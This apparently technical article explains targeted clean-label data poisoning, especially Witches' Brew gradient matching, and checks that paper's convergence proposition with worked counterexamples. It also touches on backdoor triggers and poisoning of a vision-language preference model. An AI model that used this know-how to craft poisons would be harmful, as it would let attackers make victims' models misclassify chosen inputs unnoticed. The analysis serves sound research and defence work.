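# When training on poisoned data also serves the attacker: training loss, adversarial loss and target misclassification

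## The training loss, the adversarial loss and the poisoning problem

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker alters or adds some of the samples that a machine-learning model will learn from, without touching the finished model. The model's owner trains on them as usual, and the model then behaves as the attacker wanted. Attackers have this opportunity because training sets for image models can hold hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, far too many to inspect. According to *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two such collections, by buying expired web domains that their entries still pointed to.

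In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a model to misclassify one particular input. The example in *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) is a photograph of an otter, which the attacker wants a future image classifier to label as a Labrador retriever. The otter photograph is the *target*, "Labrador retriever" is the *adversarial label*, and whoever trains the classifier is the *victim*. The attacker cannot change the target or add it to the training set, but can alter some of the Labrador photographs already there, shifting their pixels by amounts that a person will hardly notice. These altered photographs are the *poisons*. The victim trains a new network on all the data, including the poisons, and the network then classifies the otter as a Labrador while handling other pictures about as well as before. In this example, the attacker changed 0.1% of the training images and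 shifted no pixel value by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

The same paper gives a practical scenario in which an attacker wants a luggage scanner to pass one particular suitcase as safe. The victim sees normal accuracy on validation data, deploys the scanner and notices nothing wrong before that suitcase arrives.

### What the attacker may do, and what counts as success

A threat model lists what an attacker knows and what they may change. In *Witches' Brew*, the attacker knows the architecture of the victim's network but not its random starting parameters, the order of the training data, or the random crops and flips the victim applies to the images. The *poison share*, the fraction of the training set that is poisoned, is usually below 1%. The bound on the pixel changes keeps the attack *clean-label*, meaning that a person who checks a poison labelled "Labrador" sees a Labrador.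 Flipping labels would be simpler, but the same check would expose a flipped label.

Success needs a strict definition, because a classifier with many classes can be wrong in many ways. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, separate error-specific attacks, where the attacker wants a particular wrong class, from error-generic ones, where any wrong class will do. Targeted poisoning, as the term is used here, is error-specific, so the attack fails if the network labels the otter a beaver instead of the attacker's chosen class. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) describes a game with the same winning condition, in which the attacker wins if the victim's trained model gives the target the attacker's label. In that game, the attacker flips training labels but leaves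 the inputs unchanged, and the target must not occur in the clean training data under any label.

Two other attacks, backdoor attacks and targeted poisoning, are also called poisoning. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner, to some training images, and must add the same trigger at test time to the input that the model is meant to misclassify. The attacker doesn't need to know in advance which images the trigger will appear on. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum et al., 2021) gives the example of a vision system that fails to identify anyone wearing a shirt with the trigger symbol. Targeted poisoning uses no trigger, so the otter photograph goes into the classifier unaltered.

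Attacks on overall accuracy, also called availability attacks, aim to make the model do badly on test data in general, often data the attacker has not seen. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, regard this as strictly harder than attacking specific test examples. Their own attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack had lowered it only to 91%. A targeted attacker has a much narrower aim, and the corresponding loss involves one image.

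### The two losses

A classifier with parameters $\theta$ (the numbers that training adjusts) takes an input $x$ and returns a probability $p_\theta(c \mid x)$ for each class $c$. The usual measure of its error on a sample with label $y$ is the cross-entropy

$$\ell(x, y; \theta) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The cross-entropy loss is zero when the model gives the label a probability of 1, about 0.1 at a probability of 0.9, and about 0.7 at 0.5. It grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

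Let the training set have $N$ samples, the first $P$ of them poisons, and let $\Delta_i$ be the change that the attacker has made to sample $i$ (zero for every clean sample). The *training loss* is the average over all of them:

$$L(\theta; \Delta) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(x_i + \Delta_i,\, y_i;\, \theta).$$

The *adversarial loss* is the model's loss on the target $x^t$ when the adversarial label $y^{\text{adv}}$ counts as the correct one:

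$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = \ell(x^t, y^{\text{adv}}; \theta) = -\log p_\theta(y^{\text{adv}} \mid x^t).$$

If a network gives a probability of 0.001 that the otter photograph shows a Labrador, its adversarial loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ is about 6.9. The attacker wants this loss near zero. The victim minimises the training loss $L$, never computes $L_{\text{adv}}$, and does not know that anyone wants to lower it.

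### How the victim lowers the training loss

The gradient of a loss, $\nabla_\theta$, is a vector with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. A small enough step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. In logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, the gradient for one sample $x$ is $(m - y)\,x$, where $y$ is the label, 0 or 1, and $m$ is the predicted probability of class 1. This follows from the formulas in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026). Suppose class 1 is "Labrador" and the model predicts $m = 0.2$ for the otter image $x^t$. The gradient of the adversarial loss is then $-0.8\,x^t$, so a small step in the opposite direction adds a small multiple of the otter image to the parameters. Any training data that pushes the parameters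 in that same direction helps the attacker.

*Gradient descent* repeats such steps on the full training loss:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \alpha\, \nabla_\theta L(\theta_k),$$

where $k$ counts the steps and $\alpha > 0$ is the learning rate, which sets their length. On a large training set this is slow, since every step needs the gradient of every sample. *Mini-batch stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) uses a small subset $B_k$ of the data at each step, a different one each time:

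$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \alpha\, g_k, \qquad g_k = \frac{1}{|B_k|} \sum_{i \in B_k} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x_i + \Delta_i, y_i; \theta_k).$$

Here $|B_k|$ is the number of samples in the batch, and $g_k$ is a noisy estimate of the full gradient. *Momentum* keeps the earlier batch gradients in play and lets them fade:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \alpha \sum_{j=0}^{k} \mu^{\,k-j} g_j.$$

The factor $\mu$, between 0 and 1 and often 0.9, says how much of each old gradient survives one further step. With $\mu = 0$ the formula reduces to plain SGD. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe SGD with momentum as the dominant way to train image networks. The main alternative is *Adam*, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced and which *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) still counts among the most common optimisers in deep learning:

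$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \alpha\, \frac{\hat m_k}{\sqrt{\hat v_k} + \tau}.$$

Here $\hat m_k$ is a running average of the gradients up to step $k$ and $\hat v_k$ is a running average of their squares, both computed separately for each parameter. The tiny constant $\tau$ prevents division by zero. The decay rates $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ control how quickly older gradients lose weight in the averages, and the hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero. Kingma and Ba suggest $\alpha = 0.001$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\tau = 10^{-8}$. Because of the division, Adam changes parameters with large and small gradients by similar amounts.

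### Poisoning as a two-level problem

With both losses in hand, the attacker's task fits in one line. Geiping and colleagues write it, for a single target, essentially as

$$\min_{\Delta \in \mathcal{C}} \; L_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta(\Delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta(\Delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta; \Delta).$$

The set $\mathcal{C}$ contains the permitted perturbations, which change no pixel value by more than a bound $\varepsilon$ and leave every sample except the $P$ poisons unchanged. The right-hand side is ordinary training, which produces a separate model $\theta(\Delta)$ for each candidate $\Delta$. On the left-hand side, the attacker chooses among all permitted perturbations. This is a bilevel problem. The target's pixels stay the same, so the poisons can affect $L_{\text{adv}}$ only through the victim's trained parameters.

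That is also what makes the problem hard. To improve a poison, the attacker wants to know how the final adversarial loss responds to a change in one of its pixels. But the pixel influences the gradient at the first step, hence the parameters at the second step, hence the gradient there, and so on to the end of training. For gradient descent the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \theta_{k+1}}{\partial \Delta} = \big(I - \alpha \nabla_\theta^2 L(\theta_k)\big) \frac{\partial \theta_k}{\partial \Delta} - \alpha\, \nabla_\Delta \nabla_\theta L(\theta_k).$$

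The last term is the pixel's direct effect on the current step. The term before it carries forward the effects of all earlier steps, stretched or shrunk by the curvature of the loss (the matrix of second derivatives $\nabla_\theta^2 L$). Here $I$ is the identity matrix.

A model with one parameter $\theta$, one training sample $x$ and the training loss $\tfrac12(\theta - x)^2$ shows how a sample's influence accumulates. After $T$ steps at learning rate $\alpha$, the derivative of $\theta_T$ with respect to $x$ is $1 - (1-\alpha)^T$. If $\alpha = 0.1$, the derivative is 0.1 after one step and 0.65 after ten, and it approaches 1 as training converges. Looking at a single step would therefore understate the sample's influence tenfold. For a real network, the same calculation needs the parameters at every step, and Engstrom and colleagues note that the naive version would take terabytes of storage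 even for MNIST, a small collection of handwritten digits.

For simple models with a convex training loss, every point where the gradient vanishes is a global minimum, so the attacker can replace the training run with the equation $\nabla_\theta L = 0$. In the toy case, this equation is $\theta = x$, which immediately gives the derivative 1. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) applied the idea to support vector machines, which are linear or kernel classifiers, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. In their example runs with pairs of handwritten digits, adding one point with a false label raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. However, they trained on only 100 images and aimed to reduce overall accuracy rather than misclassify one target. The method also scales badly, because the time needed to solve the equation directly grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

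Muñoz-González and colleagues dropped the requirement that the training loss reach its minimum. Their *back-gradient optimisation* runs the learner for a fixed number of steps and then works backwards through them, recomputing earlier parameters from later ones instead of storing them. In one error-specific test, the attacker tried to make a linear classifier label 8s as 3s. With poisoning points making up less than 4% of the training data, the error on 8s rose from about 20% to 50%.

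These solutions are exact only in that they compute, or closely approximate, the gradient of the attacker's objective. Following that gradient leads to a good local solution, which may not be the best one. Recent work confirms that finding the best one is still hard. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) encodes the entire training run, the attack and the test in a single optimisation problem and solves it exactly, but only for small linear models, with the starting parameters and the order of the data known in advance. Costa and colleagues studied an attack on overall accuracy and found a global optimum hard to certify even for logistic regression, where training has a unique solution.

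For deep networks, Geiping and colleagues in 2020 called direct optimisation through the training run intractable. Engstrom and colleagues have since computed the exact gradient through thousands of training steps for models with billions of parameters, by saving a few intermediate states and rerunning the steps between them. With standard training routines, however, these gradients were often infinite and generally unhelpful until they modified the routine, for instance by moving its normalisation layers. Their calculation also fixes all the randomness of the run. An attacker under the threat model above can't redesign the victim's training or foresee its random choices, so direct optimisation is still difficult, but now more because of these limits on the attacker than because the gradient can't be computed.

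### If the attacker could insert the target itself

There is one case in which the attacker needs none of this machinery. Suppose they may add the otter photograph to the training set with the label "Labrador retriever". The training loss on $N$ samples then becomes

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N} L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) + \frac{1}{N} \sum_{\text{other samples}} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta).$$

The adversarial loss is now one term of the loss the victim minimises. Cross-entropy is never negative, so $L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) \le N \cdot L(\theta)$. If the victim gets the training loss below $\log 2 / N$, the adversarial loss is below $\log 2$, the network gives "Labrador retriever" a probability above one half, and the attack succeeds. For a million samples, this means a training loss under $7 \times 10^{-7}$, which is very hard to reach. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the attacker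 only needs the network to fit this one sample. Geiping and colleagues base their argument for this case on the well-known ability of deep networks to fit arbitrary training data, including wrong labels.

Without that ability, the link is weaker, even here. Suppose a model cannot distinguish the target from nine other otter photographs, all correctly labelled, so it must give all ten the same probabilities. The training loss on these ten samples is lowest when the model assigns "Labrador" a probability of 1/10. The adversarial loss is then about 2.3, well below the 6.9 of the earlier example, and the model still predicts "otter". The adversarial loss counts towards the training loss because it is a term in the sum, but the other terms can outweigh it.

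The clean-label threat model removes the target's term from the training loss, because the target, an otter, is not in the training set and every poison is a correctly labelled Labrador. The attacker can still shape the gradient that the poisons contribute. *Witches' Brew* uses gradient matching, which chooses the perturbations so that this gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the adversarial loss. The remaining question is how closely the two losses are still linked when the attacker can only slightly perturb correctly labelled samples.

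## When a training step also lowers the adversarial loss

Gradient matching relies on the fact that when the gradients of two losses point in roughly the same direction, a small enough gradient descent step on one loss also lowers the other. How small the step must be depends on the angle between the gradients, their lengths, and how sharply the adversarial loss curves.

### Gradient alignment

Let $g_{\text{tr}} = \nabla_\theta L(\theta)$ be the gradient of the training loss over all the data, and $g_{\text{adv}} = \nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)$ the gradient of the adversarial loss. Their *gradient alignment* is the cosine of the angle $\gamma$ between them:

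$$\cos\gamma = \frac{\langle g_{\text{adv}},\, g_{\text{tr}} \rangle}{\|g_{\text{adv}}\|\,\|g_{\text{tr}}\|}.$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product (the sum of the products of matching entries), and the double bars stand for a vector's length, or norm. The alignment is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

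The attacker works with a different training gradient, that of the poisons alone. Geiping and colleagues take a clean model that has already finished training, hold its parameters fixed, and choose the perturbations $\Delta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta, \theta) = 1 - \frac{\langle g_{\text{adv}},\, g_{\text{poi}} \rangle}{\|g_{\text{adv}}\|\,\|g_{\text{poi}}\|}, \qquad g_{\text{poi}} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x_i + \Delta_i, y_i; \theta).$$

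Gradient matching would ideally make $g_{\text{poi}}$ equal to $g_{\text{adv}}$ in both length and direction at every parameter vector that the victim's training passes through, so that a step on the poisons would be identical to a step on the mislabelled target. Geiping and colleagues considered this infeasible because gradient lengths vary so much over a training run, and matched only the direction. In their test on CIFAR-10 with a poison share of 1%, the cosine objective succeeded in 91% of trials, while an objective that penalised the distance between the two gradients succeeded in 61%. The distance objective did better on very thin networks.

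*Execute Order 66* (2022) applies the idea to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns which actions to take. The target is a particular state of the environment, in which the attacker wants the agent to take a particular wrong action. By the same reasoning, an agent that follows the gradient of its training loss also lowers the adversarial loss. Here, though, the alignment involves the gradient of the loss on all the data that the agent observes. Which of the two gradients is used matters a great deal for the proof, though it hardly changes the intuition.

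### One step of gradient descent

Suppose the victim takes one step, from $\theta$ to $\theta' = \theta - \alpha g_{\text{tr}}$. The slope of the adversarial loss at the starting point tells us what happens at first. To say what happens over the whole step, we need to limit how fast that slope can change. The usual assumption is that the adversarial loss is *smooth*, in the sense that for some constant $M$ and any two parameter vectors,

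$$\|\nabla L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_1) - \nabla L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)\| \le M\,\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\|.$$

Mathematicians also say that the gradient is Lipschitz continuous with constant $M$. (Most papers write this constant as $L$, but here $L$ is the training loss.) A large $M$ allows sharp bends.

Now follow the adversarial loss along the step. After a fraction $s$ of it, the parameters have moved a distance $s\alpha\|g_{\text{tr}}\|$, so the adversarial gradient differs from its starting value by at most $M s\alpha\|g_{\text{tr}}\|$. The rate of change of the loss with respect to $s$ is therefore at most

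$$-\alpha\langle g_{\text{adv}}, g_{\text{tr}}\rangle + M s\,\alpha^2\|g_{\text{tr}}\|^2.$$

Integrating from $s = 0$ to $s = 1$ gives the *descent inequality*, often called the descent lemma:

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta') \le L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) - \alpha\langle g_{\text{adv}}, g_{\text{tr}}\rangle + \frac{M\alpha^2}{2}\|g_{\text{tr}}\|^2.$$

The middle term is the gain from moving in a helpful direction, and the last term is the most that curvature can take back. Replacing the inner product with $\|g_{\text{adv}}\|\|g_{\text{tr}}\|\cos\gamma$ and comparing the two terms gives the condition for a step that lowers the adversarial loss:

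$$\frac{\alpha M}{2} < \cos\gamma\; \frac{\|g_{\text{adv}}\|}{\|g_{\text{tr}}\|}.$$

No step size can satisfy this unless the alignment is positive. The norm of the training gradient is in the denominator because the step has length $\alpha\|g_{\text{tr}}\|$. A longer gradient moves the parameters further, and they may pass the low point of the adversarial loss and reach a region where it rises again.

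An example with two parameters shows the threshold. Let $L_{\text{adv}} = \tfrac12(\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2)$, for which $M = 1$, and start at $(1, 0)$, where the adversarial loss is 0.5 and its gradient is $(1, 0)$. Let the training gradient be $(0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1, so the alignment is 0.6. The condition holds for any step size below 1.2. At $\alpha = 0.6$ the parameters move to $(0.64, -0.48)$ and the adversarial loss falls to 0.32, the lowest value along this direction. The loss is back at 0.5 at $\alpha = 1.2$ and rises to 0.725 at $\alpha = 1.5$.

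The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and for some models it is much stricter than it needs to be. In logistic regression, the adversarial loss is a monotonic function of the inner product between the parameters and the target, so if the alignment is positive, a step of any size lowers the adversarial loss. The step-size limit matters for models such as deep networks, where the loss can fall and then rise again as the parameters move along a straight line.

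Alignment alone also does not determine how much the attacker gains. *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* compares two sets of poisons that have the same positive alignment, considering a single training step on only the poisons.

 

That 2024 paper assumes that the first set's gradient is closer to the adversarial gradient than the second set's, and that the second set's gradient is shorter than the alignment times the length of the adversarial gradient. The first set's gradient must then be longer than the second's, so for a small enough step it lowers the adversarial loss more. Suppose the adversarial gradient has length 1, the alignment is 0.5, and the poison gradients have lengths 0.4 and 0.1. To first order, the longer one lowers the adversarial loss four times as much, although the cosine objective is the same for both.

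Other attacks use the same inequality. Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, study models that learn from pairs of better and worse answers to questions about images. The attacker tries to lower the margin, which is the model's preference for the correct answer over the attacker's. They bound the change in this margin by a sum of inner products between gradients plus a curvature term with the same factor of one half. The step in their theorem includes only the poisons' contribution, because the clean data contributes the same amount whichever poisons the attacker selects. The bound can therefore be used to rank poisons, but it does not guarantee that the victim's full step lowers the margin. *Towards Poisoning Fair Representations* (2023) applies the descent inequality to mini-batch training and derives a minimum poison share. One term in this minimum grows without limit as the gradient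 of the attacker's loss shrinks, so the guarantee stops holding before the attacker's loss reaches a stationary point (a point where its gradient is zero).

### Proposition 1 and its premises

Geiping and colleagues go beyond a single step. Their Proposition 1 concerns a whole training run, and has five premises:

1. The adversarial loss is bounded below (for cross-entropy, by zero).
2. The adversarial loss is smooth, with some constant $M$.
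3. The victim trains by plain gradient descent on the full training loss, with step sizes $\alpha_k > 0$. This excludes mini-batches, momentum and Adam.
4. Each step size satisfies an upper limit, with a fixed number $\beta < 1$. In the notation used here, the paper prints it as

$$\alpha_k M < \beta\,\cos\gamma_k\; \frac{\|g_{\text{tr},k}\|}{\|g_{\text{adv},k}\|}.$$

5. The alignment lasts: from some step $k_0$ onwards, $\cos\gamma_k$ stays above a fixed $\varepsilon > 0$.

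The proposition's first four premises imply that every training step lowers the adversarial loss. Adding the fifth implies that the length of the adversarial gradient also tends to zero as training goes on. Geiping and colleagues take this to mean that the victim unwittingly converges to a stationary point of the adversarial loss, and so solves the attacker's two-level problem locally. They call lasting alignment the strongest assumption, because the attacker optimises the poisons at one parameter vector but the victim's training passes through many others.

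Both conclusions are flawed. The two objections below come from an independent check of the proposition, not from a published critique, and readers can repeat each with a few lines of arithmetic. Geiping and colleagues published the paper at ICLR in 2021, and no correction or restatement of the proposition seems to have appeared since.

### The inverted ratio

The printed limit on the step size has the training gradient on top and the adversarial gradient below. The descent inequality gives the opposite, and so does the paper's own proof, which arrives at

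$$\alpha_k M < \cos\gamma_k\; \frac{\|g_{\text{adv},k}\|}{\|g_{\text{tr},k}\|}$$

before claiming that this follows from the printed condition. (The proof also omits the factor of one half, which only makes it more cautious.)

A model with one parameter shows that the difference matters. Let the adversarial loss be $\theta^2/2$, so that $M = 1$, and start at $\theta = 1$, where the adversarial gradient is 1. Let the training gradient be 10 and the step size 1. Both gradients are positive, so the alignment is 1, and the printed condition becomes $1 < 10\beta$, which holds for $\beta = 0.5$. But the step takes $\theta$ from 1 to −9 and raises the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 40.5. The correct condition allows only step sizes below 0.2.

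A sensible victim could take such a step. Suppose the training loss is $\tfrac12(\theta + 9)^2$. Its gradient at $\theta = 1$ is 10, and the same step lowers the training loss from 50 to its minimum of 0.

The printed condition is stricter than the correct one, and so harmless, when the norm of the training gradient is at most that of the adversarial gradient. It becomes unsafe when the training gradient is much larger. The mistake therefore matters most once an attack has begun to work and the adversarial gradient has become small.

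A bound in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) has the ratio the correct way round. The steps there also follow the gradient of one loss while a second loss is of interest. The proposition allows the gradient of the first loss to be at most $G$ times as long as that of the second, and keeps the step size below $1/(M_+G)$, where $M_+$ is the smoothness constant of the second loss. The permitted step size is therefore smaller when the first gradient is longer relative to the second. The bound is used to control the error in an estimated gradient, but the geometry is the same.

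### Why the adversarial gradient need not vanish

Correcting the ratio rescues the first conclusion. The second still fails, even when the two gradients are perfectly aligned throughout training.

Suppose the training loss is $\tfrac12(\theta - 1)^2$, the adversarial loss is $\tfrac12(\theta - 2)^2$, and training starts at $\theta = 0$ with a step size of 0.5. The victim wants $\theta$ to reach 1 and the attacker wants it to reach 2, so both want $\theta$ to increase while it is below 1.

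| Step | $\theta$ | Length of training gradient | Length of adversarial gradient | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.781 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 1.125 | 0.633 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

At every step, the alignment is 1, the adversarial loss falls, and the corrected limit on the step size holds. Yet training stops at $\theta = 1$, where the adversarial gradient still has length 1. The constant step size of 0.5 violates the condition as printed, but the smaller steps needed to meet that condition would still never take $\theta$ past 1.

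The training gradient vanishes before the adversarial gradient does. As it shrinks, the victim's steps shrink too, and each one lowers the adversarial loss by less. Even infinitely many of these reductions can add up to a finite total that leaves the model far from a stationary point of the adversarial loss.

The proof does not account for this because it treats an upper limit on the step size as the actual step size. If each step were a fixed fraction of the maximum, the descent inequality would guarantee a reduction proportional to $\|g_{\text{adv},k}\|^2$. But an upper limit also allows much shorter steps, for which the guaranteed reduction can be arbitrarily close to zero.

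Geiping and colleagues adapted their proposition from Zoutendijk's theorem, which they cite from Nocedal and Wright's textbook *Numerical Optimization*. The theorem concerns a method that minimises a single function by moving in descent directions, not necessarily the steepest. If the function is smooth and bounded below, and the steps satisfy the *Wolfe conditions*, then the sum over all steps of $\cos^2\gamma_k$ times the squared length of the gradient is finite, where $\gamma_k$ is the angle between step $k$ and the direction of steepest descent. If $\cos\gamma_k$ also stays above a fixed positive number, the gradient must tend to zero.

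The first Wolfe condition requires each step to lower the function by at least a fixed fraction of the decrease predicted from the initial slope, which rules out steps that are too long. The second requires the slope along the direction of travel to flatten by a fixed fraction by the end of the step, which rules out steps that are too short. In the example above, the adversarial loss fails the second condition. Its slope at the end of the first step is 75% of the slope at the start, then 83% for the second step and 90% for the third, and the percentage approaches 100. Somebody minimising the adversarial loss directly would notice this and take longer steps. The victim never computes that loss, and has good reason to take shorter steps near the minimum of the training loss.

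### A repaired version

The missing premise is a lower limit on the length of the steps. Suppose there is a fixed $\delta > 0$ such that, from step $k_0$ onwards,

$$\alpha_k\|g_{\text{tr},k}\| \ge \delta\,\|g_{\text{adv},k}\|.$$

Keep the premises on boundedness, smoothness, plain gradient descent and lasting alignment, and replace the printed step-size limit with

$$\frac{\alpha_k M}{2} \le \beta\cos\gamma_k\,\frac{\|g_{\text{adv},k}\|}{\|g_{\text{tr},k}\|}, \qquad \beta < 1.$$

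The adversarial gradient then does tend to zero, and the proof takes three lines:

$$
\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_{k+1}) &\le L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_k) - (1-\beta)\cos\gamma_k\;\alpha_k\|g_{\text{tr},k}\|\,\|g_{\text{adv},k}\| \\
&\le L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_k) - (1-\beta)\,\varepsilon\,\delta\,\|g_{\text{adv},k}\|^2, \\
(1-\beta)\,\varepsilon\,\delta \sum_{k \ge k_0}\|g_{\text{adv},k}\|^2 &\le L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_{k_0}) - \inf L_{\text{adv}} < \infty.
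\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the descent inequality with the upper limit substituted in. The second uses the lasting alignment and the new lower limit. The third adds up the reductions, whose total cannot exceed the distance from the starting loss to its greatest lower bound (written $\inf$). The sum of squares is therefore finite, so the squares tend to zero.

The repair is correct, but its new premise is strong. In most accounts of successful training, the training gradient tends to zero. If it does, and the step sizes stay bounded, the new premise by itself forces the adversarial gradient to zero, and alignment adds little. In effect, the premise rules out the victim finishing its own task before it has finished the attacker's. A network that could fit every sample, including a mislabelled copy of the target, might satisfy the premise. It fails in the earlier example of ten indistinguishable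 otters, where the training loss reaches its minimum while the gradient for the one mislabelled otter alone is still large.

Even without the lower limit, the first line of the proof shows that the sum of $\alpha_k\|g_{\text{tr},k}\|\|g_{\text{adv},k}\|$ is finite. This sum is the distance the parameters travel, with each step weighted by the length of the adversarial gradient. If the total distance is infinite, the adversarial gradient must come arbitrarily close to zero. It also can't keep returning to some fixed size, because smoothness means that each return requires a minimum distance, and infinitely many returns would make the weighted sum infinite. So either the adversarial gradient tends to zero, or the parameters travel a finite distance and settle at a point where the adversarial gradient may have any size.

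Infinite distance is less exotic than it sounds. If a logistic regression can separate its training classes perfectly, its training loss has no minimum at any finite parameters, and gradient descent keeps increasing them for ever. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, normally prevents this, and Geiping and colleagues used it in their experiments. Actual training also stops after a finite number of steps, so a limit can only be a guide. Jian and Yang

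 avoid the question in their analysis, which covers a finite number of steps and gives a sufficient condition for the model's preference to flip by the end of them.

### The poisons' gradient and the full training gradient

The proposition also uses one symbol for two quantities. Geiping and colleagues define $\mathcal{B}$ with the gradient of the poisons alone, and *SAGE* describes gradient matching the same way. But in the proposition, $1 - \mathcal{B}$ is the alignment of the adversarial gradient with the gradient of the whole training loss. The proof needs the gradient of the whole loss because the victim's step uses all the data.

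The two can have opposite signs. The full gradient is a weighted average,

$$g_{\text{tr}} = \frac{P}{N}\,g_{\text{poi}} + \Big(1 - \frac{P}{N}\Big)\,g_{\text{clean}},$$

where $g_{\text{clean}}$ is the average gradient of the clean samples. Suppose that the poison share is 0.1%, and that in a model with one parameter the adversarial gradient and the poisons' gradient are both 1. The alignment on the poisons alone is perfect. If the clean gradient is −0.01, the full gradient is about −0.009, its alignment with the adversarial gradient is −1, and a training step raises the adversarial loss.

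To first order, a training step changes the adversarial loss by the sum of a poison term and a clean term. The perturbations affect only the poison term, so an attacker can improve the poisons without knowing the rest of the training set. Whether the improved poisons outweigh the clean data depends on the number of poisons and the size of their gradients. The proposition is sound on this point only if the alignment it requires is with the full training gradient, which the attacker's objective does not directly control.

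### Step sizes and smoothness in real networks

Checking the step-size limit on a real network requires the smoothness constant $M$, which nobody knows for a large network. Geiping and colleagues instead compare the bound from the proposition with 1. They reason that gradient descent converges only if the step size times $M$ is below 1, so 1 can stand in for the unknown product. A plot in their appendix shows this comparison during training for one network on poisoned data and another on clean data.

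This substitution has two flaws. The smaller is that gradient descent can converge with a product above 1. On the loss $\theta^2/2$, where the constant is 1, a step size of 1.5 multiplies $\theta$ by −0.5 each time and converges quickly. For quadratic losses the true limit is 2, and since the proof also left out a factor of one half, the two errors cancel. The larger flaw is that whether training converges depends on the smoothness of the *training* loss, which is an average over many samples, but the proposition depends on the smoothness of the *adversarial* loss, which concerns a single image. In logistic regression, the constant for the adversarial loss is a quarter of the squared length of the target vector, while the constant for the training loss is at most a quarter of the average squared length of the training vectors. The adversarial loss can therefore have a much larger constant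 if the target vector is unusually long. The plot is a rough check that the step sizes are plausible, and doesn't verify the premise.

The smoothness premise does not strictly hold for the networks in these experiments. They use the *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019), a paper on attacks that alter inputs or models, notes that the loss of a network with ReLUs need not be continuously differentiable. No finite $M$ allows the gradient to jump over an arbitrarily short distance.

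Purdue University's *Automatic Differentiation Can Produce Wrong Gradients* explains that these kinks lie on a set of inputs with measure zero, so a randomly chosen input would almost surely miss them. At a kink, the gradient that standard software computes can depend on how the programmer wrote the function. But avoiding kinks at the start and end of a step does not guarantee the descent inequality, which depends on the loss along the whole line between those two points.

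Two ReLUs can be combined into the absolute value $|\theta|$. If this is the adversarial loss, a step of length 0.1 from $\theta = 0.01$ towards zero lands at −0.09 and raises the loss from 0.01 to 0.09. The second derivative is zero at both points, so an estimate of $M$ from the local curvature would have allowed a step of any size. A short enough step still lowers the loss, but how short it must be depends on the distance to the next kink.

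Smooth activation functions would remove the kinks, but there may still be no single $M$ that works everywhere. For example, suppose a network has two layers with one parameter each, and its output is the product $\theta_1\theta_2$. With two-class cross-entropy, the second derivative of the loss with respect to $\theta_1$ is $\theta_2^2/4$ at $\theta_1 = 0$, which grows without limit as $\theta_2$ grows.

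A local smoothness constant is enough for the one-step result, because the proof uses smoothness only between the start and end of the step. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* similarly assumes smoothness only in a region that contains the relevant training paths. This is reasonable for a network with smooth activations and parameters that stay bounded. For ReLU networks, which have kinks where the ordinary gradient does not exist, *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks* (2025) uses a generalised gradient that does. It shows that, once a ReLU network without biases classifies all its training data correctly, the direction of its parameters approaches the critical points of the classification margin. The theorem covers two-class problems and the loss that the network trains on, so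 it does not apply to a second loss, such as the attacker's, that the training steps lower only as a side effect.

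## Whether the alignment lasts through a training run

Proposition 1 requires the full training gradient and the adversarial gradient to stay aligned. But their alignment can reverse as training changes the parameters, even in a two-parameter model.

### A quadratic example

Let the loss on the clean data be

$$L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) = \tfrac12\left(\theta_1^2 + 100\,\theta_2^2\right).$$

Its minimum is at the origin. The curvature is 1 in the first direction and 100 in the second, so the loss forms a long, narrow valley. The victim starts at the origin and trains on clean data and poisons together. The poisons' loss has the constant gradient $(-1, 2)$ and enters the total with a small weight $w$:

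$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + w\,(-\theta_1 + 2\theta_2).$$

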